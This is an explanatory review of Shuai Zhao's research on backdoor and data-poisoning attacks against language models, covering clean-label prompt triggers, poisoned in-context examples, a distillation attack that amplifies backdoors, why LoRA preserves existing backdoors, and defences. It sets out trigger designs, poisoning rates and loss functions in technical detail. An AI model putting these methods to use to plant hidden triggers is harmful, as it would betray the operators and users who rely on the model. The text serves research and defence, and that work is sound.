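# Shuai Zhao's research on backdoor and data-poisoning attacks against large language models

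## Who is Shuai Zhao, and what must an attacker control to plant a backdoor?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which can be a word, a sentence, a sentence structure or the wording of a prompt. An owner who tests the model on ordinary examples will therefore see normal behaviour. The risk comes largely from how people now obtain large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Few organisations can train one from scratch, so most download a model that someone else built, adapt it with data from elsewhere, or pay a third party to do the work. Each of these steps gives an outsider a chance to plant a backdoor.

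Shuai Zhao studies backdoor and data-poisoning attacks against large language models, and defences against them, at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Zhao's personal web page, where the latest news dates from May 2025, lists a 2024 doctorate from Jinan University in Guangzhou, with a year as a visiting student and six months as a research assistant at NTU along the way, and then a postdoctoral post at NTU under Anh Tuan Luu. A trade-press article, Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, gives Zhao's title as research fellow. Since 2023 Zhao has published both attacks and defences, including the defence *P2P* (2025), with various co-authors. Luu is a co-author of most of the papers.

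NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025) gives an everyday example of the harm a backdoor can do. A model that summarises radiology reports answers "no treatment needed" whenever its instructions contain a planted nonsense word, even if the patient needs treatment.

### The basic terms

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". An attacker wants it to label a review "negative" whenever the review contains one fixed, harmless-looking sentence, such as a remark about where the reviewer sat. That sentence is the trigger, and "negative" is the target label.

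Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, state the condition formally. Let f be the model, x an ordinary input with correct label y, and x′ an input that contains the trigger. Then

f(x) = y for every clean test input, and

f(x′) = target label for every triggered test input.

Real models rarely meet either line exactly, so researchers report how close they come. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that it gives the target label. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, count only inputs whose true label differs from the target. This is sensible because a model with no backdoor should also label a bad review "negative". If the attacker adds the seating remark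 to 1,000 favourable reviews and the model labels 950 of them "negative", the ASR is 95%. A classifier with no backdoor would still score 5% if it mislabelled 50 of the same reviews, so a small ASR is not evidence of a backdoor.

An attacker usually produces such a model by training it on both clean reviews with their correct labels and triggered reviews with the target label. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, and here the total loss includes both kinds of review. As long as the trigger is rare in ordinary text, learning one kind hardly interferes with learning the other, so the model can stay accurate on clean reviews.

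In data poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor by altering some of the training examples. In weight poisoning, the attacker releases a model whose parameters already contain the backdoor, for others to fine-tune (train further on a smaller dataset for their own task). The two overlap because attackers commonly poison weights by first training the model on poisoned data.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. In a poisoned-label attack on the film classifier, the attacker puts the seating remark into favourable reviews and relabels them "negative". Anyone who rereads those examples can spot the error. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the remark only to reviews that really are negative, so every label stays correct. This is stealthier, but the model is less likely to learn the trigger because the rest of the review already accounts for the label. Zhao,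 Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, use information theory to argue that a trigger that adds no information about the task is likely to drop out as training compresses the input.

### Four levels of access

What the attacker must control differs a good deal from paper to paper, and a success rate means little without it.

The attacker may control **some of the training data**, contributing examples while the victim does the training. Anyone who publishes a dataset that others reuse could do this, as could a contractor the victim pays to label examples. ProAttack, which uses ordinary prompt wording as its trigger, can be carried out this way (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023, *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*). Zhao told Help Net Security that attackers would likely use open-source datasets and shared prompt templates, since users often adopt templates written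 by others. The victim at least has the data and can inspect it.

An attacker can control the whole training process when a victim who lacks computing power outsources it. The attacker then chooses the examples, the training method and the loss, and returns a finished model whose behaviour may be all the victim can observe. A commercial fine-tuning service could do this, as could a single dishonest employee there. Zhao and colleagues assume this level of control for their weak-to-strong attack, in which a small poisoned model passes its backdoor to a large one. Poisoned data alone would not be enough for this attack because the method changes the training loss.

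**A released model that others fine-tune.** The attacker uploads a poisoned model to a public repository and waits. Almost anyone can do that much, although persuading people to download the model is another matter. The difficulty for the attacker is that the victim's own fine-tuning may erase the backdoor, so it helps to know what the victim will train on. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, the paper that introduced the PSIM defence, distinguish two cases:

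- *Full data knowledge*: the attacker knows the victim's training dataset and training process.
- *Full task knowledge*: the attacker knows only the task, and poisons the model with a proxy dataset that has a similar distribution of labels. For a classifier of short film-review sentences, the proxy was IMDB, a set of longer film reviews.

Zhao and colleagues justify full data knowledge by supposing that the victim outsourced all of the training to the attacker. This fits poorly with their experiment, in which the victim then fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean data. More plausibly, the attacker would have correctly guessed that the victim would use a well-known public dataset, or would be a former contractor who had seen the victim's private one. Zhao and colleagues themselves call full task knowledge the more realistic case, and it reduces the attack's success fairly little. With LLaMA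 and one common form of fine-tuning, the average attack success rate over three attacks was 99.52% when the attacker knew the data and 90.28% when the attacker knew only the task.

**The prompt in deployment.** Many applications wrap the user's question in a longer prompt with instructions and worked examples. ICLAttack, from Zhao and colleagues, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and assumes that the attacker writes those examples while users can only submit queries. The operator of an application built on someone else's model has this access, but a dishonest operator could simply falsify the model's answers. The attack makes more sense for someone who can change only the prompt, such as the author of a template that the operator copied.

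After a backdoor is planted, someone must still supply the trigger. *ConfGuard* (2025), a defence paper from another group, distinguishes backdoors that the attacker triggers from those that users trigger unknowingly. A rival studio that posts favourable reviews containing the seating remark is an example of the first type, and the victim is the company that runs the classifier. If the trigger were a common word, users would activate it by accident and be misled themselves. An attacker with a rare trigger therefore needs a way to put text into the model's input, as well as some influence over its training. The experiments add the trigger directly to the test set, which presupposes that the attacker has this access to the input.

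### The survey of attacks and defences

In *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) classify attacks by how much fine-tuning they need, arguing that as models grow, the computing resources needed for fine-tuning increasingly determine what an attacker can do. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the survey in 2025.

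Their most resource-intensive class is full-parameter fine-tuning, which updates every parameter of the model. One example is BadGPT, which plants the backdoor in the reward model, the component that scores a chatbot's answers while it learns from human feedback.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) updates only a few existing or added parameters. LoRA, the most used form, leaves a weight matrix W of size d × k frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

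W′ = W + AB, where A is d × r, B is r × k, and r is much smaller than d or k.

Training then updates r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, that is 65,536 rather than about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. Because users share LoRA modules as small files and combine them, one group of attackers in the survey trains a malicious module and merges it with a useful one, such as a coding assistant.

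Attacks without fine-tuning rely on the prompt or on changes made while the model runs. ICLAttack, for example, exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. BadChain inserts a false reasoning step into the prompt's worked examples. Part of the survey's case for this class is that permission to alter training data or parameters is hard to get in practice, yet many of the attacks it reviews assume that permission.

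Zhao and colleagues apply their categories loosely. Under full-parameter fine-tuning, they also discuss PoisonedRAG, which plants false texts in a database that the model consults, and BadEdit, which directly modifies a small number of parameters, although neither requires full fine-tuning of the victim's model. The level of access an attack requires is probably a more useful guide for someone deciding what to guard.

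The survey divides defences into sample detection and model modification. Sample detection looks for poisoned examples or triggers and filters them out. Model modification changes the weights to remove the backdoor, for example by pruning suspect neurons or by knowledge distillation. In distillation, a student model is trained to imitate a teacher model's outputs or internal features. W2SDefense, the method in the *Unlearning* paper, uses distillation from a small clean teacher.

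The survey names several serious gaps. Most defences assume that the defender knows something about the attack, and many need extra training. Researchers have no common benchmarks, including agreed poisoning rates, and no agreed way to score attacks on generated text. Clean-label attacks work for tasks with a few labels, but there is no good equivalent yet for open-ended answers. The most important gap for a buyer is the lack of an effective test for whether a model contains a backdoor. Defenders who assume that it does use resources on clean models and may damage them, a limitation that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their own defence, PSIM.

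### The standard attacks, filters and datasets

Zhao's experiments repeatedly use the same few attacks, usually to test a defense or as baselines for a new attack. BadNet inserts rare words as the trigger. InSent inserts a fixed sentence, as in the film-review example. SynAttack rewrites the text into a particular grammatical structure, so no single word reveals the trigger. In the PSIM experiments, Zhao and colleagues ran all three in clean-label form. The original BadNet and SynAttack also changed labels, so the results in the original papers don't carry over directly.

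Three common defences modify the input rather than the model. ONION tests how much each word contributes to the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, and removes the words that raise it sharply. Back-translation translates the text into German and back into English to try to remove the trigger. SCPD rephrases the text into a fixed grammatical structure.

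ONION suits attacks that insert a stray nonsense word, which raises perplexity sharply. It can miss a fluent trigger sentence, which causes no such rise and changes little when one word is deleted. Rewriting the input can break a trigger that ONION misses, but the defender must rewrite every input, including clean ones, and some meaning is lost. On one film-review classifier in the PSIM experiments, rewriting with SCPD cut clean accuracy from 93.06% to 81.76%.

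The main test sets contain short texts with a few possible labels. SST-2 has sentences from film reviews and CR has customer reviews of products, both labelled positive or negative. OLID has social-media posts labelled offensive or not, and AG's News sorts news items into four topics. ASR is easy to compute on these tasks because there is one target label and the model either gives it or does not. But the tasks differ from what people now use language models for. A 100% success rate on SST-2 is good evidence that a trigger can control a sentiment label, but much weaker evidence about what a trigger can do to a model that writes code or acts on a user's behalf.

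### Why publish attacks?

Zhao's stated reason for publishing these attacks is to raise awareness. In the ethics statement of the ProAttack paper, Zhao and colleagues accept that attackers may use the method, but argue that users need to know a prompt may have been designed as a trigger. The ICLAttack paper and the survey contain nearly the same argument. In the survey, Zhao and colleagues also urge more work on attacks that need no fine-tuning, because these could reveal how backdoors operate and so help with safe deployment. Zhao's comments to Help Net Security cover the attack's feasibility and how far LoRA can serve as a defence, but not disclosure.

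Publishing an attack also shows attackers how to carry it out. The ethics statements mention this danger in a clause but do not weigh it. They set out no staged release, and the ProAttack and ICLAttack papers both link to public code. Raising awareness is a good reason to tell people that an ordinary prompt can act as a trigger, but a weaker reason to release a working implementation. A better reason, which the statements do not give, would be that other researchers need the code to check the results and test defences.

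Both attack papers left effective defences to future work, so the attacks were public before there was a remedy. NTU reports that the team later devised a defence against ProAttack that significantly reduced the number of successful attacks. It appeared in a 2025 journal paper, two years after the attack.

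## Can correctly labelled examples or ordinary prompts carry a backdoor?

Yes, at least in models that sort short texts into a few categories. The evidence for newer chat models is weaker.

A clean-label trigger is harder for a model to learn than one paired with false labels. ProAttack, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, uses the prompt, which every training example contains anyway, as its trigger.

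### A prompt wording as the trigger

In prompt-based learning, the owner wraps each text in a template that states the task. For the film-review classifier, the template might ask "How did the reviewer like this film?" or "Is this review good or bad?" Suppose the target label is "negative". The attacker uses the first question for some of the negative reviews and the second for all the other reviews, both positive and negative. Every label is correct, and neither question looks odd. But the first question appears only with negative reviews, so a model can correctly predict "negative" from that question alone. After training, the attacker puts the first question in front of a positive review, and the model labels it "negative".

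In symbols, the attacker splits n training examples into two sets:

- m examples of the target class, each entered as (prompt A + x, target label);
- the other n − m examples, from every class, each entered as (prompt B + x, correct label).

The victim then minimises the ordinary classification loss over both sets, so nothing about the training procedure has to change.

Zhao and colleagues first tested this on BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. With the smaller version of BERT on SST-2, the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy was 91.68%, compared with 91.61% for a model trained with prompts but no poisoned data. The ASR was 100% on OLID and 99.54% on AG's News. In a plot of the poisoned model's internal features, the examples formed an extra cluster that matched no real category, which is consistent with the model having learned the wording as a separate signal.

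The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. On SST-2, the team altered 1,000 of 6,920 examples, or 14%. If half of the examples belong to the target class, the team altered 29% of that class.

The few-shot experiments used far fewer poisoned examples, but only because the training set was tiny. The team gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, 16 examples of each class. With six poisoned examples, which made up 19% of the 32 training examples and 38% of the 16 in the target class, the ASR on SST-2 was 96.16%. With ten, which was most of the target class, it rose to 99.89%.

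The few-shot results somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness. Zhao and colleagues chose the number of poisoned examples separately for each model and dataset to get the best ASR, which an attacker who only contributes data could not do. They also highlight the gain in clean accuracy over a model trained without a prompt, but a fairer comparison is with an unpoisoned prompted model. Against that baseline, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 82.87% to 76.06% for GPT-Neo and from 87.92% to 74.30% for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose on some other datasets, but a model's owner might well notice RoBERTa's loss of about 14 points.

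Zhao and colleagues write that six poisoned examples give GPT-Neo an ASR above 95% on four datasets, including MR, another set of film reviews, but their table gives 63.79% for MR. They may have meant CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, which reached 97.36% and is missing from their list. The ASR on MR was also erratic as the number of poisoned examples increased. It was 63.41% with two, 48.41% with four, 63.79% with six, 57.97% with eight and 83.49% with ten.

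This fits a later criticism by Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* that hand-written prompts make uneven triggers. They independently reproduced the high attack success rate on SST-2 (99.78%), but also found that similar questions set off the backdoor. Four close variants of the trigger question produced the target label for between 77.52% and 99.01% of inputs, compared with 6% to 11% in a clean model. A user who phrased the task in one of these ways by accident would get the target label for most reviews, which would quickly expose the backdoor.

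An attacker can try to prevent this by adding training examples that contain parts of the trigger question and carry a mix of labels. When Xie and colleagues did so, ProAttack's ASR dropped to about 20% at poisoning rates of 2% or less. They then recovered it by searching for a better wording and by poisoning the target-class reviews that a clean model was worst at recognising, reaching 85% on SST-2 at a 1% poisoning rate. So a careful attacker could probably do more with little data than the published ProAttack results suggest, but an ordinary wording is probably a less precise trigger than they suggest.

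Zhao has since co-written two more papers that cover both clean-label attacks and defences. *Exploring Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Language Models*, by Zhao, Luu and colleagues, starts from the same objections as ProAttack, that inserted triggers make sentences unnatural and changed labels are visibly wrong. The other paper, which Zhao and colleagues cite in their survey, is *Clean-Label Backdoor Attack and Defense*, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues.

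### Poisoned instructions

Prompt wording matters even more in models trained to follow instructions. In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune a model on many tasks at once, each described in plain language, so that it can handle tasks it has never seen. They often collect the examples from the public. The first attacks on instruction tuning came from two other groups in 2023, the same year as ProAttack.

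In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model classify any text containing a trigger name, such as "James Bond", as positive. They spread 100 poisoned examples over five of ten training datasets, which held about 5,000 examples in all, and tested the model on 13 tasks it had not been trained on. The model misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts containing the name when the poisoned examples had changed labels, and 55.6% when their labels were correct. With correct labels, the rate rose to 71.6% for 200 poisoned examples and 77.6% for 400.

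An attacker who keeps the labels correct therefore needs more poisoned examples. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that it can take up to ten times as many, although its method of altering the texts cuts the number needed to as little as a fifth.

Wan and colleagues use a simple model to work out which examples poison best, and it also shows why correct labels are a handicap. Take a classifier that counts how often each word or phrase i occurs (xᵢ), multiplies the count by a weight wᵢ, and adds up the results to get a score s. The higher the score, the more probable it is that the text is positive. For a training example labelled "positive", the gradient of the loss L with respect to the trigger's weight w_T is

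∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + eˢ).

Training moves the weight in the opposite direction to the gradient, so a large negative gradient makes the trigger count as more positive. If the text is plainly positive, s is high and the weight hardly moves. When the trigger appears once, the gradient is −0.018 at s = 4 and −0.98 at s = −4, about 55 times as large. An attacker who can change labels can get a low s by marking a scathing review "positive", whereas a clean-label attacker has to find texts that are truly positive but read as negative. Xie and colleagues' choice of hard examples follows the same logic.

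Real language models are more complex than this, and the method has had mixed results. In a test with changed labels, randomly chosen examples did better than selected ones on new sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but much worse on detecting toxic text (37.7% against 70.7%).

Wan and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to poison in this way. Their smallest model, with 770 million parameters, reached only 24.8% with correct labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) highlights this result as a new concern, given the trend towards larger models. But Wan and colleagues found the opposite in a second experiment, where the trigger was meant to ruin the model's output on any task. The average score fell by 36.9 points in the smallest model and by 25.0 in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters.

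*Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack most similar to ProAttack. The attack rewrites only the instructions attached to some examples of one class, leaving the texts and labels unchanged. As in ProAttack, every label is correct and the trigger is a plausible statement of the task. In the most successful version, ChatGPT wrote the replacement instruction, and the average ASR over four datasets was 95.36%, compared with 45.97% for the best attack that altered the texts.

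Instruction tuning extends such an attack to other tasks. After Xu and colleagues poisoned a model on one dataset, it also gave the target answer on other tasks when the prompt contained the poisoned instruction, even where that answer made no sense. Training on human feedback weakened the attack somewhat. On SST-2, the ASR was 96.5% for the base version of Llama 2 70B and 76.3% for the chat version. Adding a few clean examples to the prompt lowered the chat version's ASR to 42.2%.

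One weaker variant, which changed a single word of the instruction to a synonym, had an average attack success rate of only 12.40%. Models seem to separate close wordings poorly, so the attacker has to choose a wording clearly different from the ordinary one. Any wording that resembles the chosen one is then likely to set off the backdoor too, which helps explain the stray activations in ProAttack.

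*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), a defence paper, still describes instruction tuning as vulnerable to poisoning, especially when the data comes from human annotators or open sources.

### Poisoned examples in the prompt

ICLAttack moves the poison from the training data to the prompt. The prompt holds about a dozen labelled examples followed by the user's text, and the model picks the most probable label given all of it:

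predicted label = the y that maximises p(y | instruction, examples, user's text).

The model's parameters determine p, and the attacker changes only the text that p is conditioned on. The backdoor is therefore present only while the poisoned examples are in the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues tested two forms of attack, both of which leave every example correctly labelled. The first poisons the demonstrations (the worked examples). The attacker adds a trigger sentence to some of the negative ones, and the model then labels a user's text "negative" if it contains the same sentence. The second poisons the demonstration prompts, the few words that link a text to its label. Most examples might read "It was positive" or "It was negative", while some of the negative ones read "This sentence was negative". When the unusual link words follow the user's text, the model answers "negative" whatever the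 text says.

When four to six of the examples were poisoned, the ASR on Meta's open OPT models averaged 95.0% over three datasets. On Falcon-180B, the largest model in the study, the ASR on SST-2 was 86.58% with the trigger sentence and 80.76% with the changed link words. Clean accuracy did not fall in either case.

These results depend heavily on where the trigger is placed. With OPT-6.7B, a trigger sentence gave an ASR of 99.78% at the end of each text, 36.19% at the start and 19.80% at random positions. With OPT-30B, the corresponding figures were 85.15%, 11.00% and 9.02%. A sentence at the end comes right before the label, so it may work much as the changed link words do. An attacker who could only insert the sentence in the middle of a longer text would usually fail.

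Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had much less success with the attack. In *ELBA-Bench*, they measured an ASR of 43.50% on SST-2 and 22.50% on AG's News with Llama 2 7B Chat, and between 12% and 15% on question answering with GPT-4. The first two figures may reflect no effect at all, because if the count includes texts whose true label was already the target, a model with no backdoor would score about 50% with two equally common labels and 25% with four. The prompts or the trigger position may also have differed from those in the original experiments. Even so, the phrase "universal vulnerabilities" in the ICLAttack paper's title seems too strong. Zhao and colleagues do report an ASR of 92.67% for GPT-4 on a summarising task, but there they changed the labels and added biased instructions, so that result is weak evidence about the clean-label attack.

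An attacker who writes the whole prompt may not need ICLAttack, because they could just add an instruction to answer "negative" whenever a certain phrase appears. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an attack based on malicious instructions reached 100% on SST-2 with the same Llama model.

The best reply is that the poisoned prompt can pass an inspection. An operator who reads a copied template, or the prompt a third-party program puts around the user's text, finds a dozen correctly labelled examples and no strange instruction. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a third-party spam filter. A spammer who supplied the filter's examples could get messages through by including the trigger.

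This reply works for the trigger sentence but much less well for the changed link words. If a copied template put those words after every user's text, the model would label everything "negative", and the operator would soon notice. To avoid that, an attacker would have to change the wording only for chosen queries, which requires control of the running application. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless describe this form of the attack as closer to real-world use, because it leaves the user's text untouched.

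The trigger sentence could still reveal the attack. In one of Zhao and colleagues' templates, a remark about watching a film follows a complaint about a dirty hotel. They did not test whether people who review templates would notice this, although the case for the attack largely depends on reviewers missing it.

### How many poisoned examples are enough?

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Share of training set or prompt | ASR |
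|---|---|---|---|
| ProAttack on GPT-Neo 1.3B, SST-2 | 6 | 19% | 96.16% |
| ProAttack on BERT, SST-2 | 1,000 | 14% | 100% |
| Instruction tuning, changed labels | 100 | about 2% | 92.8% |
| Instruction tuning, correct labels | 100 | about 2% | 55.6% |
| Instruction tuning, correct labels | 400 | about 8% | 77.6% |
| ICLAttack on OPT-6.7B, SST-2 (trigger sentence) | 4 to 6 | a third to a half | 99.78% |

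Public datasets keep growing, so supplying enough examples for an attack would become harder if the attacker needed a fixed share of the data, but not if they needed a fixed number of examples.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published experiments that separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. They studied pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

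ProAttack's results don't show whether a clean-label attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the training set. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples within training sets of a fixed size, but they did not keep six poisoned examples and add more clean ones. In a training set of 6,920 examples, six poisoned ones might still be enough, or the attacker might again need to poison 19%.

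The October 2025 finding is also hard to apply to clean-label attacks. In that study the trigger made the model produce gibberish, and nothing else in the text would have led the model to do so. In a clean-label attack, the model can also learn to predict the label from the other words in the review. Wan and colleagues' figures suggest that this matters a lot, since 100 examples with changed labels did more damage than 400 with correct ones.

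## Does updating only a few parameters block a backdoor or preserve it?

Updating only a few parameters can make it harder to plant a backdoor in a clean model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data, but usually leaves an existing backdoor in place. Zhao and colleagues reported both effects in 2024, but Zhao's later experiments suggest that the protection against new backdoors is weak.

### Planting a backdoor in a clean model

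Zhao and colleagues compared full-parameter fine-tuning with LoRA on OPT-1.3B, a small open model. They trained it on film reviews from SST-2, adding a trigger to some of the negative reviews and keeping every label correct. With BadNet, which inserts a rare word, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.23% after full fine-tuning and 15.51% after LoRA. ProAttack's ASR fell from 99.89% to 37.84%. With LoRA, the ASR stayed higher for InSent, which uses a fixed sentence (78.22%), and SynAttack, which uses a grammatical trigger (81.08%).

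Adding poisoned examples strengthened the attack less under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. The BadNet ASR approached 100% under full fine-tuning once there were more than 250 poisoned examples, but under LoRA it reached only 54.57% with 1,500, more than a fifth of the training set. When the team increased the share of parameters that LoRA trained from 0.12% to 3.68%, the ASR rose from 15.51% to 74.92%.

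Part of this resistance comes from the correct labels. In a separate test with changed labels, the attack success rate against LoRA was 60.84% on SST-2 and 89.19% on CR product reviews.

### Fine-tuning a model that is already poisoned

In the PSIM experiments, Zhao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model with full-parameter training, checked that the ASR exceeded 95%, and then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. The results below are for an attacker who knew the user's task but not the dataset.

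| Model and attack | User's clean dataset | ASR after full fine-tuning | ASR after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNet | SST-2 | 77.63% | 99.70% |
| RoBERTa, BadNet | SST-2 | 13.75% | 99.74% |
| LLaMA, InSent | SST-2 | 14.19% | 100% |
| LLaMA, BadNet | CR | 99.58% | 100% |
| BERT, BadNet | CoLA | 99.62% | 100% |

LoRA preserved the backdoor almost completely in all five cases. Other PEFT methods gave similar results, though there was some sign that training more parameters helps remove a backdoor. P-tuning v1 and v2 both train a few added vectors and leave the model's own weights unchanged, but v2 trains more vectors. On RoBERTa, the average ASR over three attacks was 90.43% with v1 and 58.83% with v2.

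As the last two rows of the table show, full fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor but often fails, so a user who pays for it as a defense may get no protection. On CoLA, the ASR for BadNet and InSent stayed above 98% after full fine-tuning in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. On SST-2, LLaMA's ASR for InSent after full fine-tuning was 99.67% when the attacker knew the user's dataset and 14.19% when the attacker did not.

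### How both effects can follow from a small update

Fine-tuning starts from the model's existing weights and changes them only as much as needed to reduce the training loss. LoRA adds just a small correction to those weights, so the model tends to stay close to the original.

Poisoned examples with correct labels only weakly train a clean model to respond to the trigger, because the rest of the review already accounts for the label. If the model is already poisoned, training on clean examples doesn't directly remove the backdoor, because those examples don't contain the trigger and the backdoor therefore adds nothing to the loss. Full fine-tuning may still erase the backdoor as a side effect of updating all the weights, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

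A backdoor may also survive because the poisoned model has little left to learn. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) measured the accuracy of poisoned models on SST-2 before any clean fine-tuning. RoBERTa already scored 81.27% and BERT 75.84%, because the attacker had trained them on similar reviews. But this can't be the whole explanation, since LLaMA scored 51.13%, about chance, and its backdoor still survived LoRA.

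Luong and Chen argue that what matters most is the strength and direction of LoRA's update, more than its low rank. They analyse a classifier with one linear layer, poisoned weights W and a LoRA update ΔW, which is multiplied by a scaling factor s. Let σ be a matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch an input. On a triggered input, the correct label then beats the target label when

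s > [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × [σ(W) / σ(ΔW)].

Here ρ_bd is how strongly the poisoned weights favour the target label when the trigger is present, ρ_cl is how strongly the update favours the correct label, and ρ_tr is how much the trigger can disturb the update. The result requires ρ_cl to be larger than ρ_tr. A weak update makes σ(W)/σ(ΔW) large, which puts the threshold out of reach. (As written, the paper's assumption sets only a minimum for ρ_bd, whereas the result needs its actual value or a maximum. Setting it to 1 repairs the argument.)

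They then tested this on LLaMA by multiplying a trained LoRA update by larger and larger factors, which leaves its rank unchanged. ASR stayed near its maximum at first, then dropped sharply, although very large factors also reduced clean accuracy. This is good evidence that low rank alone does not protect a backdoor.

RoRA, a modified version of LoRA, makes the update stronger and steers it away from the directions that dominate the poisoned weights. It cut the BadNet attack's success rate against LLaMA on SST-2 from 100% to 2.31%, but the InSent attack's success rate against RoBERTa on CoLA was still 74.90%. The RoRA paper's figures for ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning largely match those in the PSIM paper, so they do not independently confirm Zhao's results.

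### The weak-to-strong attack

An attacker who plants a backdoor with LoRA saves computing power but may get a low attack success rate. The weak-to-strong attack is meant to fix this with knowledge distillation, which developers normally use to compress a large teacher model into a small student. Zhao and colleagues reverse the sizes, using BERT as the teacher and models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters as students. They first called the method W2SAttack and later FAKD, short for feature alignment-enhanced knowledge distillation.

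The attacker first plants the backdoor in the teacher with full-parameter fine-tuning, which is cheap for a small model. The attacker then uses LoRA to train the student on poisoned data, minimising a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α·L_CE + β·L_KD + γ·L_FA.

- **L_CE** is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. It is high when the student gives a low probability to the label in the dataset, so it keeps the student accurate and also teaches it a little of the backdoor.
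- **L_KD** is the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's logits, the raw scores for each label before the model converts them into probabilities.
- **L_FA** is the mean squared distance between their final hidden states, the internal features from which each model computes its scores. The two models' features differ in length, so the attacker adds a layer to the teacher that converts them.

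Matching the teacher's logits probably helps because they contain information that the labels lack. In a clean-label attack, a negative review has the label "negative" with or without the trigger. But a poisoned teacher can give "negative" a much higher score when the trigger is present, and the student can match that score only by responding to the trigger.

With BadNet on SST-2, the attack raised OPT's ASR from 15.51% to 94.94%. The average over OPT, LLaMA, Vicuna and Mistral rose from 35.91% to 94.39%. Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the loss to see what each contributed to the ASR on OPT:

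| Loss used to train the student | SST-2 | CR | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 15.73% | 28.07% | 73.07% |
| Cross-entropy and output matching | 72.28% | 34.10% | 92.11% |
| Cross-entropy and feature matching | 14.08% | 27.86% | 70.58% |
| All three | 94.94% | 98.75% | 94.11% |

Feature matching had no effect without output matching. With it, feature matching added 65 percentage points on CR, 23 on SST-2 and only 2 on AG's News. The paper does not explain why the gain varies so much.

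The attack also works with full fine-tuning, where adding the teacher raised ProAttack's attack success rate from 26.51% to 100% with only 50 poisoned examples. The teacher therefore seems to amplify a weak trigger signal regardless of why it is weak.

Zhao and colleagues write that clean accuracy is unaffected, giving the example of InSent on SST-2, where the average fell by only 0.7 points. But on CR, OPT's accuracy fell further, from 91.10% to 87.87% with BadNet and from 92.00% to 86.71% with SynAttack. A victim with a comparable model might notice a five-point drop.

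The attacker has to control the student's training as well as poison the teacher. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA student on clean data with a poisoned teacher, the ASR was about 2% on all three datasets. The student never saw the trigger in training, so it could not copy the teacher's response to it. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who distils from an untrusted teacher with their own clean data, although it is one experiment with one rare-word trigger.

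### The information-bottleneck explanation

Zhao and colleagues explain LoRA's resistance with the information bottleneck, a theory on which a model learns by compressing its input X into features Z that keep what is useful for predicting the label Y. The quantity to minimise is

I(X; Z) − β·I(Z; Y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells you about another, and β sets the balance between compression and prediction (it is unrelated to the β in the attack's loss). Minimising I(X; Z) discards detail from the input, while the other term rewards keeping whatever predicts the label.

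They argue that compression tends to discard a clean-label trigger as irrelevant to the task, and that PEFT makes this worse because it changes so few parameters. They state that the mutual information I(Z; Y) is no higher under PEFT than under full fine-tuning, and that the weak-to-strong attack leaves it at least as high as ordinary PEFT does. They call both inequalities corollaries but do not derive them, and they do not measure mutual information in any experiment.

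The paper also treats minimising cross-entropy as optimising the bottleneck formula, but cross-entropy has no term that rewards discarding information. Another problem is that the trigger is informative in the poisoned training set, because it appears only with the target label. Suppose half of SST-2's 6,920 training reviews are negative and the attacker adds the trigger to 1,000 of those. The trigger then supplies an average of about 0.16 of the one bit needed to determine a review's label. It would be more accurate to call the trigger redundant, since the review's other words usually supply the same information.

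The inequality for PEFT also fits poorly with the accuracy results. If LoRA's features contained less information about the label, one would expect LoRA to classify clean reviews less accurately. In the paper's comparison on OPT, LoRA had the higher clean accuracy in all twelve combinations of attack and dataset.

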